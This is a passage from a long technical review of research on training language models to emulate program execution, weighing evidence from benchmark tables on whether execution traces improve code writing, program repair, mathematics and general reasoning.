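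Transfer may be weak because the model mostly loses the skill when it stops writing out program states, which leaves little to help it write programs. In the same researchers' main experiment, a Llama model that wrote out a compact scratchpad reached 79.7% on CRUXEval-O, a test of output prediction. In this experiment, a model trained on the same format but answering without it scored only 38.8%, barely more than the 36.4% of the model trained without traces. Nye and colleagues found the same with long addition, where practice with written steps did not help models that had to answer directly.

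In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of presenting traces, using DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They fine-tuned each model on pairs of faulty and repaired programs, with or without traces, and then on ordinary coding tasks. The paper describes the traces as part of the model's input in some places and part of its output in others, which makes the study harder to interpret.

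The last column of this table averages the five formats and was calculated from the paper's results. The repair task uses faulty solutions to MBPP problems, and the contest problems are easy ones from LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Test | Before tuning | Tuned without traces | Tuned with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | Repair | 17.7% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | MBPP | 71.9% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
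| DeepSeek-Coder | Contest problems | 40.8% | 35.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama | Repair | 20.1% | 29.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama | MBPP | 58.6% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| Llama | Contest problems | 27.3% | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| Gemma | Repair | 20.9% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemma | MBPP | 63.7% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Gemma | Contest problems | 32.8% | 6.7% | 9.4% |

The researchers conclude that traces do not significantly help. They point out that models without traces had the best score in seven of nine comparisons on code writing. But all seven of those models had either no fine-tuning or no repair data, so the count is weak evidence about traces. The results are more favourable when the comparison is with models tuned the same way but without traces. Traces slightly helped Llama and Gemma write code, though they made DeepSeek-Coder worse on contest problems. On average, they made all three models slightly worse at repair,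 even though the traces were in the training data for that task.

These differences are small compared with the effects of the training itself. Fine-tuning cut Llama's score on contest problems by more than half, with or without traces. Llama scored 73.7% on MBPP when trained only on code-writing examples, far above any version that had the repair stage. Updating all the parameters instead of a small added set changed scores by as much as 21.6 points. Because the results depend so heavily on these other choices, the experiment can rule out a large benefit from traces but not a small one.

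### Repairing programs with a real trace

The best-known positive result is for a different task, program repair. In NExT, Ni and colleagues gave the model a faulty program, its tests and the trace of a real run, and asked it to explain the bug and fix the program. The model had to find where the recorded values differed from what the program should have produced.

In one example, a program meant to extract the words between quotation marks removes the marks and splits the text at the commas. The trace shows that the list contains " PHP", with a space in front, while the test expects "PHP". Someone reading only the code could easily miss the space.

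Models did not use traces well without training. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, sometimes mentioned errors that were not in the trace. The researchers therefore trained it on its own successes:

1. The model writes 32 explanations and repairs for each problem that it can rarely solve.
2. A program runs the repairs and keeps those that pass all the tests.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the surviving explanations and repairs.
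4. The improved model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

After training on repairs of MBPP programs, the model fixed 49.3% of a separate set of 1,468 faulty programs in one attempt, up from 23.2%. These figures probably slightly overstate the gain, because the researchers used the same set to choose the best training round. On a second benchmark, made from HumanEval problems, the score rose from 32.2% to 42.5% without further training.

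Most of this improvement did not come from the traces, as a comparison on the MBPP repairs shows:

| Training | Tested with traces | Tested without traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| On successful repairs, with traces | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| On successful repairs, without traces | – | 44.1% |

In NExT, a model that never saw a trace raised its repair rate from 19.0% to 44.1% by training on its own successful repairs. Access to traces added about four points before training and about five after. When tested without traces, the model trained with them did worse than the model that had never seen any. NExT is therefore good evidence for giving a model a real trace when one is available, but not for training a model to emulate programs.

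Execution traces also do not always help when a model gets them as input. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raw traces made program repair worse. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025) describes TraceFixer, a 2023 model that outperformed a code-only version by 13% on artificial bugs but did poorly on real ones.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried traces as feedback. A model wrote eight solutions to a contest problem, received a report on how they failed, and tried again for up to four rounds. Compared with feedback from ordinary test results, traces in NExT's format raised the scores of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) by about seven points. They did not help Marco-o1 or phi-4, two models built for reasoning. The scores move in steps consistent with a test of only 26 problems, which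 would make seven points about two problems.

### Rewards for correct states

The most encouraging results for emulation come from reinforcement learning. ExecVerify trains a model first on execution and then on code writing. Tang and colleagues compared it with a version that skipped the first stage and went straight to the unit tests, and with one whose first stage rewarded only final answers. In the table below, both versions with a first stage also had the warm-up on a larger model's reasoning.

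| Test | Unit tests only | Outcome reward first | White-box reward first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.2% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| MBPP | 85.3% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 64.4% | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 13.5% | 14.4% | 18.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 4.1% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| BigCodeBench, full | 49.3% | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 23.0% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

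The paper claims a gain of up to 5.9 points over training on unit tests alone, but its table shows a largest gain of 10.1 points, on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. The 5.9 figure matches the gain on MBPP over the original model.

Part of the average gain of 3.2 points over unit tests alone may come from the extra training in the first stage. The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both versions had the same warm-up and used the same collection of programs. The version trained with the white-box reward scored an average of 2.2 points higher than the one trained with the outcome reward. This is the best evidence that learning correct intermediate states helps a model write code, though it comes from one set of training runs.

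Wang and colleagues tested StepCodeReasoner on code writing without further training on that task. They again compared it with CodeReasoner, which was rewarded only for outcomes.

| Model with 7 billion parameters | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, the starting model | 88.4% | 83.5% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| CodeReasoner | 87.6% | 82.4% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
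| StepCodeReasoner | 90.1% | 85.0% | 19.4% | 64.8% |

The paper reports a 3.5% improvement over CodeReasoner, which had become slightly worse at writing code. Compared with the starting model, StepCodeReasoner gained only 1.4 points on average. On HumanEval, that is about three more problems. The gain is much smaller than the model's improvement in output prediction on CRUXEval, but it is a case of transfer without practice at writing programs.

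### Why the results differ

There is only weak evidence that explanations in ordinary language transfer better than formatted traces, which may be too unlike ordinary text. When Ni and colleagues trained their model to repair programs without explaining the bug, it did about as well in a single attempt as when it was trained to explain, and slightly better on the HumanEval repairs (44.5% against 42.5%). Explanations did help when the model had ten attempts, because its repairs were more varied. They were also useful to people, with raters judging 48 of 104 of the trained model's bug explanations fully correct, compared with 27 for the original model. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that only one format, a type of explanation, improved repair in all three of their models, by at most 1.3 points.

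The training method seems to matter more. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two existing sets of explanations about execution. The model's average score on code writing rose from 51.0% to 52.1% with SemCoder's data and fell to 49.0% with CodeI/O's, so imitating explanations did little. Reinforcement learning did not guarantee improvement either, since CodeReasoner also used it and got worse. Both ExecVerify and StepCodeReasoner did better than versions or rivals with only outcome rewards. A plausible reason is that a model can imitate an explanation or guess an output without getting the intermediate values right.

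The choice of benchmark probably matters too. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggest that standard coding benchmarks may not depend much on knowing the program state, and expect larger gains in writing tests or using a debugger. ExecVerify's results partly fit this idea. Its largest gains were on contest problems, where solutions often depend on loops and changing variables. On the full BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely heavily on libraries, a first stage of execution training made almost no difference. This may be because learning to track variables does little to help a model remember the names of library functions. But the ExecVerify training programs also used few libraries, so lack of practice could equally explain the result.

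In SWE-bench, the model can change the project's code and run the tests, so it has less need to predict what a change will do. Even accurate emulation might therefore help little there, and the flat score in Meta's experiment doesn't rule out a benefit where running code is slow, expensive or impossible.

A model that can predict what code will do may also fail to use that skill when it writes a program from start to finish, because nothing makes it stop and work out what its own code would do. *CWM* includes an example of a model doing so. It writes a solution to a contest problem, makes up input-output pairs to test it, and compares its own prediction with the results of actually running the program. Meta's team had not trained it directly to do this.

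## Whether it improves mathematics, logic and general reasoning

The most ambitious claim about training on program runs is that it also helps a model with problems that contain no code. Several studies report gains that seem to support this, but many of the gains are only a point or two, and most of the studies cannot show that practice at following programs caused them.

### The hypothesis

Programs and everyday problems often call for the same procedures:

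| Procedure | In a program | In an ordinary problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | A loop adds each price to a total | Working out a shopping bill |
| Case analysis | An "if" statement chooses between two rules | Deciding which ticket price applies to a passenger |
| Search | A function tries every combination of coins | Finding a seating plan that suits every guest |

The hypothesis is that a model can learn such procedures by predicting what programs do, and then apply them when there is no program to follow. *CODEI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training on code teaches these procedures poorly. The reasoning in raw code is implicit and mixed with irrelevant detail, and a model that practises writing programs must also get the syntax right. A model that predicts a program's run in ordinary language practises the procedure without having to produce correct syntax.

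As with code writing, a fair test needs a comparison model that has trained on the same amount of other text.

### Learning from results alone

*TAPEX* (2021) tested an early, narrower version of the idea by training a model to imitate a SQL engine, the software that answers formal queries about a database. The model learned to predict the results of running automatically generated queries. On four benchmarks about tables, it beat the best earlier scores by 2.3 to 4.8 points. Answering a question about a table is similar to answering a database query, so the benchmarks were close to the task the model had trained on.

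Pi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning Like Program Executors*, extended the method to ordinary text. They call program executors "crystallized knowledge of formal reasoning" and expected language models to absorb that knowledge by imitation. They tried three executors:

- A calculator. Each of 4 million examples lists up to 30 named numbers and a formula that adds or subtracts up to three of them.
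- A logic solver. Each of 1 million examples gives some statements of the form "if p, then not q" and asks whether another statement follows.
- A SQL engine, whose queries combine arithmetic, comparison, counting and nested conditions.

The models predicted each result directly, without intermediate steps. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the benchmarks. Practice with the calculator raised the score of BART-Large, a language model of the time, from 66.2% to 75.2% on DROP, a set of questions about passages that often require arithmetic. Practice with the logic solver raised another model, RoBERTa-Large, from 36.7% to 38.9% on LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension. The SQL engine gave BART-Large these results:

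| Benchmark | Type of question | Without SQL practice | With SQL practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Math word problems | 12.4% | 33.5% |
| DROP | Arithmetic about a passage | 66.2% | 77.7% |
| EQUATE | Whether a statement about quantities follows | 62.6% | 66.5% |
| TAT-QA | Tables combined with text | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| HotpotQA | Connecting facts from several passages | 65.6% | 66.5% |

The largest gains came on questions that need arithmetic, and the smallest on HotpotQA, where the model has to connect facts. This suggests that BART learned specific operations it had lacked, more than a general ability to reason. The calculator exercises also resemble DROP in requiring the model to pick a few relevant numbers out of many. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that the calculator and logic exercises depend heavily on the task each is meant to help with, and they added the SQL engine for that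 reason.

### Learning from explanations

Later researchers trained models on reasoning in ordinary language instead of bare results. Li and colleagues had a large model, DeepSeek-V2.5, rewrite code files as self-contained functions, each with a description in words and a small program that generates inputs. Running these functions produced 3.5 million examples from about 455,000 files. In roughly half of the examples, the task is to predict the output, and in the rest it is to find an input that would produce a given output. DeepSeek-V2.5 also wrote the reasoning for each answer.

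This reasoning does not always follow the program. For example, one function finds the fewest coins that make up an amount by going through the coins in order and comparing, at each step, using a coin with skipping it. For the amount 25 and coins worth 1, 4 and 7, the reasoning in the training text instead covers the cases of three, two, one and no coins worth 7, and reaches the correct answer, four coins. A model trained on this text practises solving the coin problem rather than emulating the program in the strict sense.

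The researchers trained four base models on the CodeI/O dataset and then on 1.18 million general instruction examples. For comparison, they replaced CodeI/O with 3.5 million examples from either WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from the web, or OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of math solutions. They also made a second version, CodeI/O++, by telling DeepSeek-V2.5 when its answer was wrong, letting it try again, and including both attempts and the feedback in the training text.

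CodeI/O raised the average over 14 benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with instruction tuning alone. But three of the 14 test output or input prediction, which is the task in the training data. The table gives the average of the other 11, which cover mathematics, science, logic, common sense and reading. This average was calculated from the paper's results.

| Base model | Instruction tuning only | WebInstruct | OpenMath-Instruct-2 | CodeI/O | CodeI/O++ |
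|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.9% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 55.0% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite 16B | 54.5% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

CodeI/O still helped every model, by about two points for Qwen and one for the others. It beat both comparison datasets on the two models that specialise in code. On Llama and Gemma, the math solutions did slightly better than CodeI/O, but CodeI/O++ roughly matched or beat the math solutions.

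Training on the math solutions improved Llama's mathematics more than training on CodeI/O did. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, CodeI/O raised Llama's score from 49.9% to 53.8%, while the math solutions raised it to 58.9%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the math solutions lowered Llama's score from 40.6% to 38.2%, while CodeI/O raised it to 43.5%.

*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports larger gains. Its dataset, called TraceMind or TracePile in different versions of the paper, contains 2.6 million explanations (about 19 billion tokens). The explanations follow the code step by step, and some answer questions about a variable partway through the run. Programs that solve math problems account for 45% of the examples, classic algorithms for 36% and contest programs for 18%. The table shows average scores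 on nine math benchmarks for base models trained on TraceMind alone, and on 11 for a comparison in which models with and without TraceMind training received the same instruction tuning.

| Base model | Original | TraceMind | Instruction tuning only | TraceMind, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 63.4% | 55.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 64.8% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
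| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 78.8% | 73.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.9% | 76.4% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

The original models had no instruction tuning, so any training on questions and answers might have helped them. Once both versions of Llama 3.1 had the same instruction tuning, the gain fell from 7.4 points to 2.4. Llama 3 kept a gain of 6.4 points, but about half of that came from one small test of SAT questions, where its score rose from 40.6% to 75.0%. Most of the SAT scores are consistent with a test of 32 questions, on which that rise would be 11 more correct answers.

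Much of the remaining gain in mathematics probably comes from the math problems in the training data. Without them, Llama 3.1 averaged 60.6%, only 0.6 points above instruction tuning alone. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-Coder, training on ordinary math solutions gave 82.1% on GSM8K and 51.1% on MATH, slightly above TraceMind's 80.8% and 50.8%. Training on explanations of how a program runs as it solves a math problem therefore seems to teach mathematics about as well as training on direct explanations of the solution.

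Some of the largest gains do not show transfer. The original Llama 3.1's score on GraphInstruct, a set of problems about networks, rose from 33.0% to 69.2%, but the researchers had used GraphInstruct's generator to produce their training examples about networks. They also produced training examples with the generator for CLRS, another of their tests of algorithms.

Results on logic are weaker. With instruction tuning, Llama 3.1's average on four tests of logic and general knowledge rose from 37.6% to 38.9%. Its score rose from 61.5% to 67.0% on RuleTaker, where a model applies written rules to facts, but fell from 27.0% to 24.7% on KORBench, which gives the model unfamiliar rules to follow.

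The most convincing evidence comes from four reasoning tasks in ordinary language. In one, Tracking Shuffled Objects, the model must follow a series of swaps, much like those in the earlier program that swaps the values of five variables. Training on TraceMind raised a Qwen2.5 model's score on this task from 68.4% to 87.6%. The gains on multi-step arithmetic, logical deduction and a puzzle about liars were between 5 and 10 points. It makes sense that practice at tracking variables would help most with tracking objects. However, the researchers report no score on these tasks for a model trained on a different dataset of the same size.

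### From a function to a training text

Jung, Zhou and Chen kept more variables constant in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025). One function in their paper shows how they turn code into training data. It writes a number in base 7, a system that uses only the digits 0 to 6:

```
def main_solution(num):
    if num < 0:
        return '-' + str(main_solution(-num))
    elif num < 7:
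        return str(num)
    else:
        return str(main_solution(num // 7)) + str(num % 7)
```

`//` divides and drops the remainder, while `%` gives the remainder. The function calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers until one is below 7, then puts the digits together.

The researchers run the function on the input 100 with Snoop, a Python tool that records each executed line and each change to a variable. Without the individual lines, the record looks like this:

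| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| Call | num = 100 |
| Call from inside the function | num = 14 |
| Call from inside the function | num = 2 |
| Return | "2" |
| Return | "20" |
| Return | "202" |

Next, they give Qwen3-32B the question, the input and the record, and ask it to turn the record into a train of thought without writing code or mentioning the record. For this run, a suitable text would be: "100 is not below 7, so I divide it by 7. That gives 14 with a remainder of 2, so the last digit is 2. Dividing 14 by 7 gives 2 with a remainder of 0, so the digit before it is 0. Since 2 is below 7, it is the first digit. The answer is 202."

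Each example pairs this text with the question, the code and the input. A smaller model then learns to write the text from those three, without seeing the record. The researchers discarded runs longer than five seconds, records longer than 300 lines and programs that use random numbers, which left about 15,000 examples.

To test whether the recorded run matters, Jung and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B explain the same kind of examples from the code alone, in the style of CodeI/O. They used OpenAI's o3 to check a sample of 200 texts for mistakes. By this check, the intermediate steps were correct in 91.5% of the texts based on a recorded run and 73.0% of those written from the code alone. In one text written from the code alone, Qwen3-32B had to list the six arrangements of the letters "hrf". It wrote "rhn" for one of them but still gave the correct list at the end.

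Even text written from a recorded run may not follow the program's steps. Another program solves a counting-out game, in which 17 people stand in a circle and every third person leaves, by removing people from a list one at a time. The text written without a record traced these removals but reached the wrong answer, 13. The text written with a record reached the correct answer, 11, but used a standard formula for the puzzle instead of tracing the removals.

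The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on each kind of text. In the table, "coding" is the coding part of LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions. "Other" is the average score on six tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, calculated from the paper's results.

| Training text | 4B: coding | 4B: other | 8B: coding | 8B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 58.9% | 45.8% | 60.3% |
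| Programs to write | 28.5% | 50.3% | 37.5% | 47.1% |
| Recorded runs, not rewritten | 8.3% | 41.1% | 33.5% | 43.1% |
| Explanations without a recorded run | 39.3% | 59.9% | 37.1% | 61.4% |
| Explanations of a recorded run | 44.5% | 60.9% | 58.2% | 62.1% |

Access to the recorded run raised coding scores by 5 points for the smaller model and 21 for the larger one. On the other tests, it raised each model's scores by only about one point. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how correct execution affects general reasoning.

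Training on the unprocessed records cut the smaller model's score on LiveBench's math questions from 59.5% to 3.1%. Qwen3 normally reasons in words before it answers, and fine-tuning only on formatted traces seems to have stopped it from doing so. This result is evidence against using such data by itself, but it is only weak evidence about mixing traces with other text during mid-training, as Meta did for CWM.

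Li and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether the explanations were correct. About half of DeepSeek-V2.5's first answers were wrong, and Li and colleagues kept them in CodeI/O. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 57.2% over all 14 benchmarks when trained on the full dataset, and 56.5% when trained without the wrong answers. It averaged 56.7% with a random half of the data, wrong answers included, and 56.6% when the wrong explanations were replaced with correct outputs but no reasoning.

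Removing the program from the question, so that the model saw only the description of the problem, barely changed the average, which fell from 57.2% to 56.8%. If emulating the program were the source of the benefit, removing it should have lowered the average more. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from millions of worked solutions to varied problems, and that programs were a convenient way to produce them.

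### Learning without a teacher

All these datasets depend on text from a larger model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model instead writes its own exercises, and a Python interpreter checks its answers. The training uses reinforcement learning, with no human-written problems and no explanations to imitate.

Each exercise comes from a program, an input and the matching output. Using the doubling function from the beginning, the three would be the function itself, 6 and 24. The model practises three kinds of task:

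- Predict the output, given the program and the input 6.
- Find an input, given the program and the output 24.
- Write the program, given a description and several pairs such as 6 and 24. The interpreter tests the result on pairs that the model has not seen.

The same model proposes the exercises and solves them. The interpreter runs each proposed program twice before accepting it, to check that it works and gives the same output both times. The model earns rewards for solving exercises and for proposing ones it can learn from. Because some tasks are harder than others, the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same task and role, which makes six averages for three tasks and two roles. The reward depends on answers rather than intermediate states, but the models still learned to step through programs and write down intermediate results.

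The researchers tested the models on three code-writing benchmarks and six math benchmarks:

| Starting model | Code before | Code after | Math before | Math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0% | 55.2% | 27.5% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2% | 54.9% | 18.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6% | 61.6% | 23.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0% | 63.6% | 20.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5% | 31.6% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

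These are by far the largest gains in mathematics from training that contains no math problems. Qwen2.5 7B did as well as SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of the same model that was trained by reinforcement learning on 8,500 math problems and scored 38.5%.

Reinforcement learning on other coding tasks improved mathematics scores much less. The paper reports an average gain of 0.65 points for these models, but most of them started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that already scored 37.0%, so they had less room to improve. Two AceCoder models are a fairer comparison because they started from the same Qwen2.5-Coder 7B model as *Absolute Zero*. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, compared with 15.2 for *Absolute Zero*.

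Ordinary instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5 7B from 27.5% to 37.0%, nearly the level that *Absolute Zero* reached, which also suggests another explanation. The base model may already have been capable of much of the mathematics but answered badly, for instance by not working through a problem or by giving its answer in the wrong form. Reinforcement learning on any task that rewards careful reasoning could bring out that ability. The small gain for Llama 3.1, which started at only 3.4%, is consistent with this explanation.

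Predicting a program's output, the task closest to emulation, accounts for less than half of the gain in mathematics. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained only on this task scored 32.0%, 4.5 points above the starting model. Adding input prediction raised the score to 33.3%, and adding program writing as well raised it to 38.4%, the best result.

### Other explanations for the gains

At least four things besides execution could explain why a model improves after this kind of training. It may be imitating a stronger model's way of reasoning, or it may simply have trained for longer. The training data may overlap with the tests. The model may also have learned how to write an answer of a suitable length. The studies control for these to different degrees:

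| Explanation | CodeI/O | TraceMind | Jung and colleagues | *Absolute Zero* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a stronger model | Partly controlled | Not controlled | Controlled | No such text |
| More training | Equal number of examples | Partly, for one base model | Same training setup | Partly controlled |
| Overlap with tests | Checked | Present in some tests | Same source programs | Model invents the tasks |
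| Practice at answering | Partly controlled | Partly, for one base model | Answer lengths differ | Not controlled |

To control for the influence of the stronger model, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 rewrite the answers in WebInstruct, so that the same model wrote both datasets. This improved WebInstruct's scores, but CodeI/O still had the higher average on Qwen and Llama. That average includes three tests of output and input prediction. Without them, the original WebInstruct already matched CodeI/O on Llama, so the rewritten version might have surpassed it. Matching the number of examples also does not guarantee that the datasets contain equal amounts of text.

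Their check for overlap is more convincing. They searched the training data for any run of 13 words that also appears in a test question, ignoring numbers and punctuation. Only two benchmarks had matches for more than 0.1% of their questions: a set of output-prediction tasks from the coding site LeetCode (21.5%) and KORBench (5.1%). Removing the matching questions left the changes in score almost the same. A search for shared wording can miss rephrased problems, but it rules out simple copying as the main cause.

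Answer length makes the results of Jung and colleagues harder to interpret. Every model could write at most 16,382 tokens, and some ran out before giving an answer. On LiveBench, the untrained 8B model hit this limit 116 times, the version trained on explanations without recorded runs hit it 83 times, and the version with recorded runs hit it 54 times. Answers from the version with recorded runs were also about 30% shorter on average than the untrained model's. Part of its improvement may therefore come from finishing more answers rather than from reasoning better. Shorter answers are useful, but they are not the benefit the hypothesis predicts.

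*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of damaging the training data. Its 3,331 experiments used instruction data in ten programming languages and models from five families. Disrupting the structure of the code harmed performance more than disrupting its meaning, especially on mathematics and code. This is evidence against the hypothesis, because what a program does when it runs depends on its meaning. The evidence is indirect, though, because the models trained on code rather than on records of its execution.

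Formatted traces have not shown much benefit for mathematics either. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues saw only a small change on GSM8K in their fine-tuning experiments.

### How to isolate the effect of execution

A better experiment would give several copies of a model training texts that differ only in whether the intermediate states are true. Researchers could start with one set of programs and inputs, record the runs, and have a single model write an explanation of each. They could then use these explanations in two forms, and add a third set of texts for comparison:

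| Training data | Intermediate states | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| True runs | From the real run | Correct |
| Shuffled runs | From the same program with another input | Correct |
| Other problems | No program involved | Correct |

All three sets should come from the same writing model and have the same number of tokens. Software should swap the values after the model has written the explanation, because a model given the wrong values might correct them or write a more confused text. Each copy would then go through the same instruction tuning and take tests that contain no code, with an output limit high enough for it to finish its answers.

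If true runs gave better results than shuffled ones, the content of the execution would matter. If true and shuffled runs helped equally, and more than the other problems, the benefit would come from the form of the text, as in the maze experiments, where traces from the wrong maze helped as much as correct ones. If all three helped equally, programs would be valuable only as an easy source of exercises.

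The tests would have to be large. If two models each get about 60% of questions right, each would need to answer about 19,000 independent questions for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, but some popular math tests have only 30 questions. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can differ by a point or more.

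Jung and colleagues came closest to this design, with the same writer and the same source programs. But their explanations without recorded runs were mostly correct, so accuracy differed much less than it would with shuffled states. The difference of about one point outside coding could therefore understate the value of true states, or it could be due to chance or to the difference in answer length.

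## Emulating code that an interpreter cannot run

The most obvious objection to emulation is that interpreters run code faster and more reliably than language models do. A model with access to an interpreter should therefore normally call it.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared emulating programs with running them. They gave six models 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting, graphs and optimisation. Each model wrote a Python program for each problem and then predicted its result, and the researchers ran the same program in Python. The models' predictions were right 17.4% of the time, and Python's results were right 48.8% of the time. Only Python's result was right in 33.1% of cases, and only the model's prediction was right in 1.6%. Even the 1.6% may overstate what emulation adds, because a model can ignore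 its faulty program and solve the problem directly.

Most of the six models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x22B, and the gap was narrower for stronger ones. But other work points in the same direction. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary models with an interpreter can match or beat reasoning models, which are expensive to train. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, recommends having the model propose a procedure and ordinary software execute it.

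### Where calling an interpreter fails

An interpreter needs a complete program. If a line calls `is_sarcastic(sentence)` and nobody has written that function, Python stops with an error, and writing a reliable version would be very hard. A language model can read the sentence and supply "True" or "False".

An interpreter also cannot run a complete program if something the program depends on is missing, such as an old package, a private database or a web service. Beck and colleagues suggest that a model could stand in for file reads, requests to other services and calls to the operating system. But the model can only guess some of the values these return, because the line that opens a file, for example, does not determine what the file contains.

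Other runs are possible but expensive or dangerous, such as a job that occupies hundreds of machines or a script that deletes customer records. McMilin proposes code world models for such cases. Code written by a language model is also risky to run, so developers normally run it in a sandbox. Wang and colleagues present StepCodeReasoner as a way to predict what code will do without a sandbox. However, their model gets nearly a fifth of intermediate values wrong, so its prediction that a script is harmless would be a weak safeguard.

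Finally, an interpreter only runs forwards, but a programmer who gets a wrong output may want to know which input could have produced it. Some conventional debuggers can step backwards, but only through a run that has already happened.

### Chain of Code

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between Python and a language model. The method dates from 2023 and needs no extra training. The model sees three solved examples and writes a program for a new question, and the program may call functions that do not exist. Software then tries to run the program in Python one line at a time. If Python reports an error, the software shows the model the question, the earlier lines and the history of program states, and the model writes the new state. The software converts that text back into Python values and moves on to the next line.

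One of their questions asks how many fruits a person has, given an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The model writes:

```
objects = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peaches": 2,
           "apple": 1, "pepper": 1, "plum": 3}
num_fruits = 0
for object in objects:
    object_is_fruit = is_fruit(object)
    if object_is_fruit:
        num_fruits += objects[object]
answer = num_fruits
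```

Nobody has defined `is_fruit`, so the run alternates between Python and the model:

| Line executed | Who runs it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| `num_fruits = 0` | Python | num_fruits = 0 |
| `for object in objects` | Python | object = "orange" |
| `object_is_fruit = is_fruit(object)` | Model | object_is_fruit = True |
| `if object_is_fruit` | Python | no change |
| `num_fruits += objects[object]` | Python | num_fruits = 1 |
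| `for object in objects` | Python | object = "violin" |
| `object_is_fruit = is_fruit(object)` | Model | object_is_fruit = False |
| … | … | … |
| `answer = num_fruits` | Python | answer = 7 |

The model makes six small judgments, and Python does the counting. The expected answer, 7, leaves out the pepper, although a botanist would call it a fruit. An undefined function cannot be run, so a checker has no real result to compare with the model's value.

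Li, Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because language models found them difficult. The scores are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the comparison between versions is still informative:

| Method | All tasks | Algorithmic tasks | Language tasks |
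|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 55% | 41% | 67% |
| Chain of thought | 72% | 71% | 74% |
| Python only | 48% | 80% | 18% |
| Model emulates everything, writing states | 63% | 58% | 68% |
| Python tries the whole program, model takes over if it fails | 82% | 95% | 70% |
| Chain of Code, line by line | 84% | 95% | 74% |

Emulating the whole program gave worse results than reasoning in ordinary language. On multi-step arithmetic, emulation scored 0%, chain of thought 48% and Python 100%. Chain of Code beat chain of thought only on the algorithmic tasks, where Python could run much of the code, and tied with it on the language tasks.

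Line-by-line execution beat the simpler fallback by two points, and one task, Hyperbaton, accounts for the whole difference. In Hyperbaton, the model must pick the sentence whose adjectives are in the usual English order. The model labels each adjective as a size, shape, color and so on, and Python checks the order of the labels. Line-by-line execution scored 98% on this task and the fallback scored 62%. Few of the other tasks needed Python and the model to take turns.

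Both methods scored much lower when the examples in the prompt came from other tasks, with Chain of Code falling to 61% and chain of thought to 55%. GPT-4, a stronger model, gained less from Chain of Code. With three examples from the same task, it scored 91% with Chain of Code and 88% with chain of thought.

### CoGEX: writing and emulating a pseudo-program

*Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search* (Weir, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write a pseudo-program, call it on an input, and emulate the entire run without using an interpreter. The model even emulates functions that have no body. The method, called CoGEX, is intended for tasks that are hard to express as code, such as judging a person's motives or the emotion in a sentence.

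One of their examples asks for the plural of "corpus". In outline, the model writes a program like this one:

```
def pluralize_word(word):
    # Step 1: identify the ending of the word
    ending = identify_ending(word)
    # Step 2: find the rule for the plural
    rule = find_pluralization_rule(word, ending)
    # Step 3: apply the rule
    plural = apply_rule(word, rule)
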